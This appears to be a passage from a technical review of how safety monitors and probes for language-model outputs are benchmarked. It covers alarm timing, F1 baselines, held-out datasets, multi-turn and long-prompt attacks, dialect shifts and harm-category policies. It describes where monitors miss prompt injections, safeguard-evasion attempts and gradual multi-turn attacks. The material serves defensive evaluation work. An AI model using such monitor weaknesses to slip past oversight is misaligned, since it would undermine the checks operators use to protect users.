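Every measure in the first table scores an alarm before the onset at least as well as one at the onset. *NExT-Guard*'s timing study suggests that early alarms are common. For 300 responses, the study plotted the hand-marked onsets and each monitor's first alarms as fractions of the response length.

Two streaming monitors, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the 7-billion-parameter version of SCM, fired near the beginning of responses much more often than the annotators found unsafe content starting there. The alarms of *NExT-Guard*'s own monitor closely followed the pattern of the annotated onsets. *NExT-Guard* concludes that the other two monitors react to isolated keywords before any unsafe content appears.

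That conclusion is plausible, but matching patterns are weak evidence of good timing. Suppose one response becomes unsafe a fifth of the way through and another four-fifths of the way through. A monitor that fires at four-fifths in the first and at one-fifth in the second would match the overall pattern exactly, despite being late in the first response and early in the second. The distance between alarm and onset within each response would be much better evidence, but the paper doesn't report it.

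The Qwen team's test also seems to show the opposite, since the first alarm fell within the first unsafe sentence in about 86% of 813 responses. The test didn't count earlier alarms as correct, so at most about 14% of the first alarms can have come too early. The two results may differ partly because one team marked sentences and the other marked tokens. In "Wait there until people come out, then walk in past them", annotators might mark "walk" as the first unsafe word. An alarm at "Wait" would then be in the right sentence but seven words early. This difference in labeling can't explain alarms many sentences before the onset, so the choice of responses probably matters too.

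Raising an alarm before the onset may still be a good decision. In an example from the Kelp paper, a model answers a request about a cyberattack. Kelp's score stays between 0.24 and 0.48 during the opening disclaimer, rises from 0.53 to 0.80 as the response sets up a "hypothetical experiment", and exceeds 0.9 when the response reaches concrete technical steps. The Kelp team considers it a strength that the probe can stop the response at the middle stage, when further elaboration could turn the text into an attack guide. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe would not raise an alarm until the response reached the technical steps.

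The main argument for stopping early is that the monitor may miss the harm when it appears. Suppose that 100 responses open with a promise to help someone get into a cinema without paying, and that 90 of them go on to explain how. Stopping all of them at the promise prevents 90 harmful answers but also blocks 10 harmless ones. A monitor that waits and catches 80% of the harmful answers in time prevents 72. Most people would accept blocking 10 harmless answers to prevent 18 more harmful ones if the harmful answers explained how to make a weapon, but perhaps not if they explained how to get into a cinema without paying.

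If the user sees each word immediately, an alarm at the onset of harm comes too late to hide the first harmful words. If the service instead holds back each sentence until the monitor has checked it, as SentGuard's buffer does, the user sees no harmful text as long as the monitor detects the harm at once. This makes the case for alarms before the onset considerably weaker. They still save computation, but they also end some responses that would have turned out harmless.

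Some of the "early" alarms in *NExT-Guard*'s study may also come from monitors trained on labels that followed a broader policy than the annotators used. For example, such a policy might count the output as unsafe from the point where the model promises to help.

A benchmark can report early alarms separately, though it can't settle these choices for every operator. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose a way to do this for any failure with a known onset. They use separate data to set each monitor's threshold for a chosen error rate, such as false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. They then measure how often the monitor fires at all, how often its first alarm comes before the onset, and by how many tokens.

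They also compare each monitor with alarms at random moments, because some alarms will precede the onset by chance. If a response of 200 tokens becomes unsafe at token 120, a single alarm at a random token comes before the onset about 60% of the time. An early alarm in 60% of such responses is therefore no evidence that a monitor can predict unsafe output.

De Negri and colleagues tested the method on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. They trained linear probes on three models and found that AUC was a poor guide to early warning. In one model, the probes at every layer had an AUC of at least 0.96, but the best layer's probe flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop began as the worst layer's. A rule that checked only whether a response had reached the limit had an almost perfect AUC, although it can never give an early warning.

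They also ranked 27 probes by AUC on one set of responses and by early warning on another. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they ranked the probes by early warning on both sets, tau was 0.94.

Results may differ for harmful content. Every loop in that study ran to the token limit, which made complete responses unusually easy to classify, and harmful answers have no such obvious sign.

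### What flagging everything would score

F1 can also look high when a monitor does almost nothing useful. A monitor that flags every response has a detection rate of 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe responses, p. Its F1 is therefore:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 ÷ (p + 1) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

A detector that flags every response has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of responses that are unsafe. This is 0.18 if 10% of responses are unsafe and 0.75 if 60% are. With p at 0.55 and 0.595, the formula gives 0.710 and 0.746, which are scores that several older probes share in Kelp's comparison. On S-Eval, where 533 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, it gives 0.695, which is also the streaming F1 of one version of DSA.

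The formula also changes how Kelp's own results look. The Kelp team tested the probe on five models that answer questions about images, using prompts from FigStep. Each model wrote its own 200 responses, so the share of unsafe ones differs:

| Protected model | Unsafe responses | F1 of flagging everything | Kelp's streaming F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67 | 0.502 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
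| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 119 | 0.746 | 0.803 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 132 | 0.795 | 0.847 |
| InternVL3-8B | 147 | 0.847 | 0.862 |

Kelp's F1 rises in the same order as the number of unsafe responses. Its highest score, on InternVL3-8B, is only 1.5 points above what flagging every response would achieve, while its lowest score is 23 points above. There is little reason to believe that Kelp works best on InternVL3-8B, though a reader who looked only at the last column would probably conclude that it does.

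Kelp's F1 of 0.862 on InternVL3-8B does not determine its false alarm rate, even when the number of unsafe responses is known. Kelp could have caught 141 of the 147 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 39 of the 53 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 74%. It could also have caught 116 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 6 safe ones, a rate of 11%. Both results round to an F1 of 0.862.

One chart in *NExT-Guard* has a line showing the score a detector would get by flagging everything. This score is easy to calculate, and every benchmark that reports F1 should include it.

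### Kelp's effect on harmful output

The Kelp team also measured how much the monitor reduces the whole system's harmful output. Without the monitor, 16.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses to WildGuard's test prompts were harmful. When the team replaced every flagged response with a standard refusal, the share fell to 3.1% with Kelp classifying complete responses, and to 2.0% when a single flagged token was enough to flag the response.

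The remaining share is the same quantity as Residual Hazard in its simplest form, so it depends on how unsafe the model was to begin with. Together with the F1 scores, it also makes it possible to work out the rates that the paper doesn't give. The test has 1,725 responses, 284 of them unsafe, and the following counts reproduce both published figures:

| | Kelp on complete responses | Kelp during generation |
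|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses remaining (published) | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| F1 (published) | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Unsafe responses caught | 231 of 284 (81%) | 250 of 284 (88%) |
| Safe responses flagged | 31 of 1,441 (2.2%) | 66 of 1,441 (4.6%) |

By F1 score, streaming made Kelp slightly worse. The streaming version caught 19 more unsafe responses but raised 35 more false alarms. An operator might well prefer it, but its detection rate could be higher simply because it flags responses more readily.

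The 2.0% also understates how much unsafe output users would see, unless the service holds back the entire response. The test replaces the whole response after an alarm, so even an alarm at the last token counts as a complete success.

To check whether Kelp harms ordinary answers, the team used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.74 without Kelp to 7.66 with the streaming version. Replacing about 1% of the answers with refusals would cause a drop of this size if each refusal scored 1, but so could small variations in GPT-4's scoring. The result is reassuring for everyday requests, but it is much weaker evidence about safe answers on sensitive subjects. Such answers are common in WildGuard, where Kelp's false alarm rate was 4.6%.

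The team compared Kelp with two methods that change the model's output directly. SafeDecoding, which alters how the model chooses its tokens, left 14.4% of responses harmful, and Model Surgery, which edits the model's weights, left 16.1%. Both had lower MT-Bench scores than Kelp, at 7.61 and 7.56. Kelp's advantage is large, but its developers ran all the tests. The evaluators also supplied Kelp's refusals, whereas models using the other two methods had to generate safe answers themselves.

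### Kelp's running cost

Kelp adds little computing time. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B took 22.68 seconds to generate 1,024 tokens without the probe and 23.10 seconds with it. This is an increase of 1.88%, or about 0.4 milliseconds per token. The increase was 2.7% for 512 tokens, although the paper gives 1.9% as the upper limit. The extra time per token should be roughly constant, so the difference is probably measurement noise.

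The probe's percentage overhead depends on how fast the model runs. The test used standard software without the optimisations that commercial services use, and the model took about 22 milliseconds per token. If the model took only 5 milliseconds, the same probe would add about 8%, unless the operator made the probe faster too. Benchmarks should therefore report the added milliseconds per token as well as the percentage.

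If one response in a thousand is unsafe, a false alarm rate of 4.6% would mean interrupting almost 4,600 safe answers per 100,000 responses. Most operators would consider that a much bigger problem than 0.4 milliseconds of computing time per token.

### Figures that every benchmark should report

A reader can compare two monitors properly only at the same false alarm rate. At a minimum, a benchmark should give:

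- the number of safe and unsafe responses, with the F1 of flagging everything if it reports F1;
- each monitor's detection rate at one or more shared false alarm rates, such as 1% and 5% of complete safe responses, with thresholds chosen on separate data and the false alarm rate that each monitor then had in the test;
- the shares of unsafe responses that the monitor flagged before the onset, soon after it, later and never;
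- the amount of unsafe text that a user would have seen before the alarm, and whether the service was holding text back;
- the added time per token and per response, with the hardware and software used.

The third item keeps missed responses from dropping out of the average. For the invented responses, it would show that monitor A flagged 50% before the onset and never flagged the other 50%, while monitor B flagged 50% before the onset and 50% later. Readers could then easily see monitor B's advantage and the early alarm that both monitors raised on the shoplifting guide.

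Current test sets are too small to measure very low false alarm rates. StreamSafe's test set has 683 safe responses, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would usually flag one of them or none. Ordinary traffic could supply many more safe responses. Because nearly all of it is safe, people could estimate a monitor's false alarm rate well by checking only the responses it flags.

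## Testing on unfamiliar prompts, conversations and models

Researchers often pool several datasets, set aside a random share of the examples for testing and train the monitor on the rest. The test examples therefore come from the same sources as the training examples. An operator's traffic comes from other sources, so a monitor that does well on a random split may do much worse in use.

### Holding out whole datasets

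A dataset usually has features unrelated to harm, such as text length, layout or phrases common in the output of the model that generated the texts. If every example in a dataset has the same label, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A detector can then score well without learning much about harm.

A leave-one-dataset-out test removes this advantage. The evaluator trains the detector on every dataset but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. Suppose a collection has four datasets, each with 100 test responses (the figures are invented):

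| Dataset | Label | Correct, random split | Correct, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service emails | Safe | 99 | 90 |
| Recipes in numbered steps | Safe | 98 | 20 |
| Crime guides in numbered steps | Unsafe | 98 | 40 |
| Threatening emails | Unsafe | 97 | 70 |

With a random split, the detector classifies 392 of the 400 responses correctly, or 98%. If the evaluator holds out the recipes, the only numbered steps in the training data are in crime guides, so the detector treats numbered steps as a sign of harm and flags 80 recipes. If the evaluator holds out the crime guides, the detector makes the opposite mistake and passes 60 of them. In total, it classifies 220 responses correctly, or 55%, and its false alarm rate rises from 1.5% to 45%.

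This test can be too harsh, because the finished monitor would train on all four datasets. It can also be too easy if the datasets overlap. For example, FineHarm took most of its responses from the WildGuard collection, so training on one would expose a detector to much of the other.

### Prompts from seventeen sources

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on detectors of malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 17 sources. The prompts include harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email.

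A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. For three other models, the AUC was above 0.99 with random splits and between 0.829 and 0.920 with datasets held out.

Part of the drop may come from combining scores from different probes into one AUC. Each held-out dataset has its own separately trained probe, and one probe may give generally higher scores than another. This lowers the combined AUC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. Such a shift would still be a problem for an operator using a fixed threshold.

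Six datasets had official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Tested with other examples from it in training | Tested with the whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. An operator who relied on the first column would expect 8 false alarms per 1,000 such emails and get 174. A possible reason is that another dataset, BIPIA, also contains emails, and 95% of its examples are malicious. Without the Enron emails in training, the probe may have learned to treat emails as dangerous, as happened with recipes in the invented example.

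Results also varied between similar datasets and between models. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, the Llama probe caught 99% and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, using the Llama activations. The probe could therefore have used the shortcut, but this doesn't prove that it did. Fomin also removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets from a version of the probe built on sparse autoencoder features. The AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features caused the gap.

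Removing information about the dataset's identity from the activations didn't help either. It lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points overall, though accuracy rose 21 points on one dataset and fell 34 on another. The information that identifies a dataset probably overlaps with the information that indicates malice, so removing the first also removes some of the second. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised held-out accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

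LlamaGuard, a ready-made text guard, caught 97% of the harmful requests, compared with 65% for the held-out probe at a similar false alarm rate. But it caught only 29% of the attempts to get around safeguards, while the probe caught 60%.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin (2026) test a different remedy in *Prompted to Discriminate*, adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the response.

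They tested three models on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and held out each dataset in turn. The table gives averages over the nine, with detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of a shared pool of harmless prompts:

| Model | AUC without instruction | AUC with instruction | Detection rate without | Detection rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
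| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

The instruction helps, but even with an AUC of about 0.95, the probes miss roughly half or more of the malicious prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. An operator might get worse results, because the threshold was set on the same harmless prompts used in the test.

The instruction's wording affects the detection rate at a low false alarm rate more than it affects the AUC. Llama's AUC rose by 3.8 points when the instruction offered the classes "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when it offered the meaningless classes "A" and "B". But at 1% false alarms, the meaningful classes raised Llama's detection rate by 20 points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8. On Gemma, just telling the model to read the message carefully raised the detection rate by about 17 points, so much of the gain there may have little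 to do with classification.

### Long prompts and conversations in the Gemini study

Both of those studies used mostly short texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on much longer texts and on requests that develop over several turns. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's input. Google used the findings when it added probes to its public Gemini services.

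The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, including only 41 multi-turn attacks. It set the thresholds on short prompts alone. The long test prompts combined a request with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks started innocently and became malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations also discussed cybersecurity but never became malicious.

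The probes differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens:

- The **mean probe** averages the scores of all tokens.
- The **moving-average probe** gives recent tokens more weight and keeps the highest average it reaches.
- The **attention probe** also averages over the whole text, but learns which tokens to give more weight.
- **MultiMax** uses several scorers, keeps the highest token score from each and adds them up.
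- The **rolling attention probe** takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

The team also designed a probe with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The last row of the table is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which was prompted to classify the text.

| Classifier | Long attacks detected | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks detected | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
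|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.9% | 0.5% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| Moving-average probe | 98.3% | 13.6% | 94.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 12.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 98.7% | 1.2% | 70.7% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax | 99.6% | 7.8% | 69.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 97.0% | 1.2% | 73.8% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 95.2% | 1.7% | 68.0% | 6.6% |
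| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9% | 0.7% | 86.5% | 19.7% |

The mean probe fails on long prompts because harmless code outweighs the request in the average. The attention probe has the same problem in a milder form. If it gives one revealing token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, that token has half of the total weight in a prompt with 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only about 0.1% in a prompt with 900,000.

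Keeping the highest score avoids this dilution, but across 900,000 tokens even very rare errors cause many false alarms. A version of MultiMax with 20 scorers flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It uses a window of ten tokens, so distant code can't dilute the window's score and a single odd token has less influence on it.

Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. A test on familiar data wouldn't have shown that either solution was needed. When Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on public datasets with similar training and test data, the ordinary attention probe had the highest median AUC (0.983).

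None of the designs handled multi-turn conversations well, even though the training data included some. The rolling attention probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. The moving-average probe caught most of them but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of just 61 harmless conversations, so the difference between false-positive rates of 4.9% and 11.5% would be four conversations, which could easily be due to chance.

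Kramár and colleagues also combine all the error rates into one weighted average, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error, at 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the rolling attention probe, although the paper also claims that a variant of this probe beats all the language models. The printed formula gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the published totals match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, Flash would still have the lower error, at about 3.1% compared with 4.2% for the probe.

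### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifier, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to the language model. For example, the cascade might allow every prompt that the probe scores below −3, flag every prompt above 4, and send those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

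Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. The team also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. These gains are uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and because the team found the best settings using the test results.

A cascade also depends on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong. If 900,000 tokens of code push an attack's average score far below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends the attack to the language model. The operator should separately check how many unsafe examples from each unfamiliar source the probe accepts without referring them to the language model.

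### What carries over to responses

All three studies classify complete inputs, so their error rates can't predict how well a monitor will work on a model's unfinished responses. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on model outputs to future work.

The case for holding out datasets also applies here, because response datasets have recognisable styles too, especially if the harmful responses come from an uncensored model and the harmless ones from ordinary models. A detector could then learn to recognise the uncensored model rather than harmful content. An evaluator should therefore hold out both the source of the prompts and the model that wrote the responses, preferably in separate tests to show which change reduces the detector's performance.

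The trade-off between averaging scores and keeping the highest one also applies, but the drawbacks of both should be less severe because most responses are much shorter than 900,000 tokens.

Adding an instruction before each reading would take more compute during generation. David and Fomin's instruction has 29 tokens, so checking a 160-token response at every token would mean processing 4,640 extra tokens. Checking it at 16 punctuation marks would mean processing 464.

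Ordinary held-out accuracy, for prompts or responses, does not measure resistance to people who adapt to the monitor.

### Training on another model's responses

Li and colleagues at Alibaba tested whether an operator who switches to a new model has to collect and label that model's responses before training Kelp, their streaming probe. They trained Kelp on responses from other models and tested it on responses from the new one. The probe read the new model's activations in both cases, but during training the new model was only processing text that other models had written.

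For Qwen3-8B, training on responses from Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well as training on Qwen3-8B's own. Training on responses from Llama-3.1-8B worked noticeably worse, especially when any single token could trigger an alarm. Training on combined responses from all the other models narrowed the gap.

The Alibaba team suggests two possible causes, that model families refuse requests differently and that they split text into tokens differently. The first is plausible, but the second seems less likely because Qwen3-8B uses its own tokenizer on the training text, whichever model wrote it. Llama's responses to the WildGuard training prompts also included fewer unsafe examples (6,111, compared with 7,182 from Qwen3-14B), which may have contributed.

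The benefit of mixing models is also hard to interpret. If the combined set was larger as well as more varied, the extra examples might account for some of the improvement. Training on one randomly chosen response per prompt would keep the size constant and show how much the variety itself helps.

The result is still useful to an operator who wants some protection when a new model launches. The operator could train a first version of the detector on responses from several older models, then check it on a small labeled sample from the new one. But the training and test prompts came from the same collections, so the experiment shows transfer to a new model without testing new kinds of requests.

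### The same request in six varieties of Arabic

Language can change while the request stays the same. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, wrote or collected 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and used a language model to translate each into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. They gave all six versions to three Arabic language models and had Qwen3Guard judge the responses. The table shows the share judged unsafe or "controversial", averaged over 11 harm categories:

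| Model | Standard Arabic | Average of the five dialects |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% |

Some categories changed more than the averages did. ALLaM's rate for intellectual property rose from 22.9% in Standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic, while its rate for weapons of mass destruction fell from 19.5% in Standard Arabic to an average of 11.4% across the dialects.

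These figures measure the models' safety rather than the guard's accuracy, but the two are hard to separate here. Suppose a quarter of a model's responses were unsafe in every variety of Arabic, and the guard caught 80% of them in Standard Arabic and 95% in a dialect. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate of unsafe responses would be 20% in Standard Arabic and about 24% in the dialect, a rise similar to Karnak's, even though the model was equally safe in both.

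The share of responses flagged as unsafe depends heavily on the guard. Across all six varieties, Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8% of Karnak's responses as unsafe or controversial, Llama Guard 4 flagged 8.8% as unsafe, and PolyGuard, which was built for 17 languages, flagged only 0.8%. When Abdelnasser and colleagues compared the guards with human labels, PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the unsafe responses.

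The paired design would suit a test of runtime monitors. An evaluator could translate the same safe and unsafe responses into each dialect, have native speakers check the meaning and mark where the harm begins, and compare detection and false alarm rates at one fixed threshold. A useful second test would use responses that the protected model wrote in each dialect, because translations may not reflect how the model normally writes.

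## Assessing monitors when harm categories change

A monitor can also lose accuracy when the harms it has to detect change. For example, a shop's assistant might have a policy against threats and fraud. If customers start asking it for fake reviews of rival shops, a new kind of harm has appeared. If the shop decides that a letter threatening legal action now counts as a threat, it has broadened an existing category. If fraud becomes more common before Christmas, the mix of harms has changed under the same policy.

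### Three ways to lose detections

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the familiar harms and 20% of a new one. Once the new harm makes up a quarter of all unsafe output, the overall detection rate is:

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5%

The old benchmark contains no examples of the new harm, so it still reports 90%.

A change in the mix of known harms can lower a monitor's overall detection rate, just as a new harm can. A monitor that catches 95% of threats and 50% of fraud has an overall rate of 86% if threats make up four-fifths of the unsafe responses and fraud the rest. If fraud becomes as common as threats, the rate falls to 72.5%. The operator could have predicted this fall by reweighting the two rates, provided the benchmark reported them separately, but can't do this for a new harm because the benchmark has no rate for it.

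Changing which responses count as unsafe changes a monitor's scores even if the monitor behaves exactly as before. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 responses, the monitor caught 80 of 100 unsafe responses and flagged 45 of 900 safe ones. Suppose a stricter policy reclassifies 30 of the safe responses as unsafe, and the monitor had flagged 12 of these. Under the new policy, it caught 92 of 130 unsafe responses, or 71%, and flagged 33 of 870 safe ones, or 3.8%. The monitor raised the same 125 alarms under both policies, but anyone who compared these figures with last year's 80% and 5% would conclude that it had become more cautious about raising alarms.

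### Two category lists and one piece of medical advice

The boundaries already differ between published lists. Abdelnasser and colleagues sorted their Arabic prompts with a list of twelve hazards from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard use MLCommons categories too. Qwen3Guard has its own list, with eight categories for responses and a ninth, for attempts to get around safeguards, that applies only to prompts. Some of the differences are easy to miss:

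| MLCommons hazard | Closest Qwen3Guard category | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | Violent | Qwen3Guard has one category for weapons and other violence |
| Child sexual exploitation | Sexual content or sexual acts | Qwen3Guard has no separate category for minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | MLCommons also names eating disorders |
| Hate speech | Unethical acts | Qwen3Guard's category also covers insults, stereotypes and some misinformation |
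| Defamation | Unethical acts | MLCommons requires a false claim about a living person |
| Intellectual property | Copyright violation | MLCommons adds trademarks and patents |
| Specialized advice | None | Qwen3Guard has no category for bad medical, legal or financial advice |

Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, meaning false information about governments, historical events or public figures. Category names are a poor guide to how the categories work in practice. Abdelnasser and colleagues inspected the AdvBench prompts that Qwen3Guard put in this political category and found that they consistently fitted MLCommons' definition of defamation, which Qwen3Guard's own policy lists under unethical acts.

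Now suppose a user reports a month of normal blood pressure readings, and the model answers, "Then you can stop taking the tablets." On a plain reading, the lists lead to different labels:

| List | Category | Label |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Specialized advice, because the answer has no disclaimer | Unsafe |
| Abdelnasser and colleagues' version | None, because they removed that category | Safe, or left out of the test |
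| Qwen3Guard | None, unless "dangerous activities" under self-harm covers it | Safe, or a matter of dispute |

Abdelnasser and colleagues removed the category because an answer of this kind can be safe if it tells the user to seek professional help, and automatic guards can't judge such disclaimers reliably. That is sensible in a study that uses guards to grade language models, but it would be a mistake in a benchmark for monitors, because it would raise monitors' scores by removing a category they are known to handle badly.

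Evaluators usually reduce these categories to "safe" and "unsafe". *UniGuard* (2026), for example, compares guards with different label sets by converting every verdict to one of the two. The comparison needs some such conversion, but it hides which policy each guard was following. If a fifth of a benchmark's unsafe responses are bad medical advice, a guard whose policy doesn't mention medical advice could apply that policy perfectly and still detect only 80% of the unsafe responses. Those misses are failures for a pharmacy but hardly matter to a company that uses its assistant to write code.

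Converting one list of harm categories to another also loses information. X-Safety, one of the datasets that Abdelnasser and colleagues used, has 14 categories, some of which describe methods of attack instead of types of harm. Ten of the 14 ended up in a group called "Others", which is included in the team's overall rate but not in their average over categories. Prompts about a new kind of harm would probably go into "Others" too, so the category average would not reflect a monitor's failures on them.

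### What "controversial" means in Qwen3Guard

The Qwen team tries to handle differences between policies by adding a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. An operator can treat such content as unsafe or safe.

Few training examples had this label, so the team produced it automatically. It split the training data in two and trained a pair of guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. The difference in proportions made one guard in each pair stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and an example became "controversial" if the two guards disagreed. (The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls the guard with extra safe examples the strict one, although the team's earlier experiments found that safe examples make a guard more permissive. The names are probably swapped,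 which wouldn't affect the labels.)

"Controversial" therefore marks cases near the edge of the team's own categories. If the training data never treated careless medical advice as unsafe, both guards would rate the answer about the tablets as safe, and it would never be labelled controversial. An operator can use the label to make existing categories stricter or looser, but it gives little protection against a new harm.

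How much the boundary matters depends on the test set. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the version that judges complete texts:

| Test set | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of seven prompt sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |
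| Average of seven response sets | 83.6 | 82.4 |

ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset have permissive labels, so the strict reading causes many false alarms there. Aegis has strict labels, and the lenient reading misses much of what those labels mark as unsafe. For responses, the largest gap between the two readings is about six points, on SafeRLHF, but scores on that dataset also vary between papers for other reasons. The Qwen team suspects that prompt datasets differ more because some developers allow a borderline prompt and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others would rather block it.

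Qwen3Guard's published average for prompts is 90.0, because it uses whichever reading scored better on each test set. With the same reading throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, which has only one setting. Qwen3Guard's lead on English prompts therefore depends on choosing the reading after seeing the results. Its lead on responses does not depend on that choice, since the best rival averages 79.9. An operator can fairly choose the reading that fits its own policy, but should make that choice on separate data.

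The third label seems to help if the operator chooses well between the lenient and strict readings. On ToxicChat, a 4-billion-parameter version trained without the label had an F1 of 71.1, while the version with it had 80.9 on the lenient reading and 66.2 on the strict one. But the version without the label gave only safe or unsafe verdicts, and an adjustable threshold on its score might have worked just as well as the third label.

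When a guard grades a language model, the result depends heavily on how borderline answers are counted. If "controversial" answers count as safe, the share of the Arabic model Karnak's answers that Qwen3Guard flags as unsafe falls from 19.8% to 9.1%. That is close to Llama Guard 4's 8.8%, though the two guards may have flagged different answers.

### Political claims as an unlisted harm

None of this measures how a guard copes with a category that its policy lacks. The Qwen team's test of politically sensitive text in Chinese comes close, because MLCommons' list has no such category. The set contains 4,038 responses, and exactly half of them are harmful under Qwen3Guard's policy. The first column of figures averages three other datasets translated into Chinese, to show how well each guard copes with the language:

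| Guard | F1 on three translated sets | F1 on political responses |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 67.7 | 22.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 76.1 | 17.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 67.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, "controversial" as unsafe | 84.3 | 90.4 |
| Flagging every response | – | 66.7 |

WildGuard's score means that it caught between 10% and 19% of the harmful political responses, depending on how many false alarms it raised. Language can't be the main reason it missed so many, given its results on the other Chinese texts. The guards had evidently learned to recognise particular kinds of harm, and this didn't help them detect false political claims.

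The Qwen team wrote both the policy and the test, so Qwen3Guard's score of 90.4 partly measures agreement with its own developers. A low score on this test isn't always a defect, because many operators wouldn't want a monitor that interrupts disputed statements about governments. For an operator that does adopt such a rule, the fall from 76 to 18 shows the risk of relying on a guard's general reputation.

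### What each extra category costs

Extra categories add false alarms in the same way as extra checks. If each category wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses, independently of the others, and any one of them can trigger the monitor, the false alarm rate for n categories is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

This gives 3.9% for 8 categories and 9.5% for 20. To keep the rate at 3.9% with 20 categories, each category could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of safe responses.

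Real categories overlap, so a safe answer about overdoses might set off the alarms for both drugs and self-harm, which counts as one false alarm. If each of 20 categories has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the overall rate could be from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the overlap. With the 29 categories of *PGuard*, the same rate per category would produce false alarms on 13.5% of safe responses if errors were independent. In the team's tests, all versions flagged less than 0.3% of responses in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and about 4 to 5% of those in WildChat, which contains real conversations. Many categories are therefore manageable, but the operator has to measure the combined rate on its own traffic.

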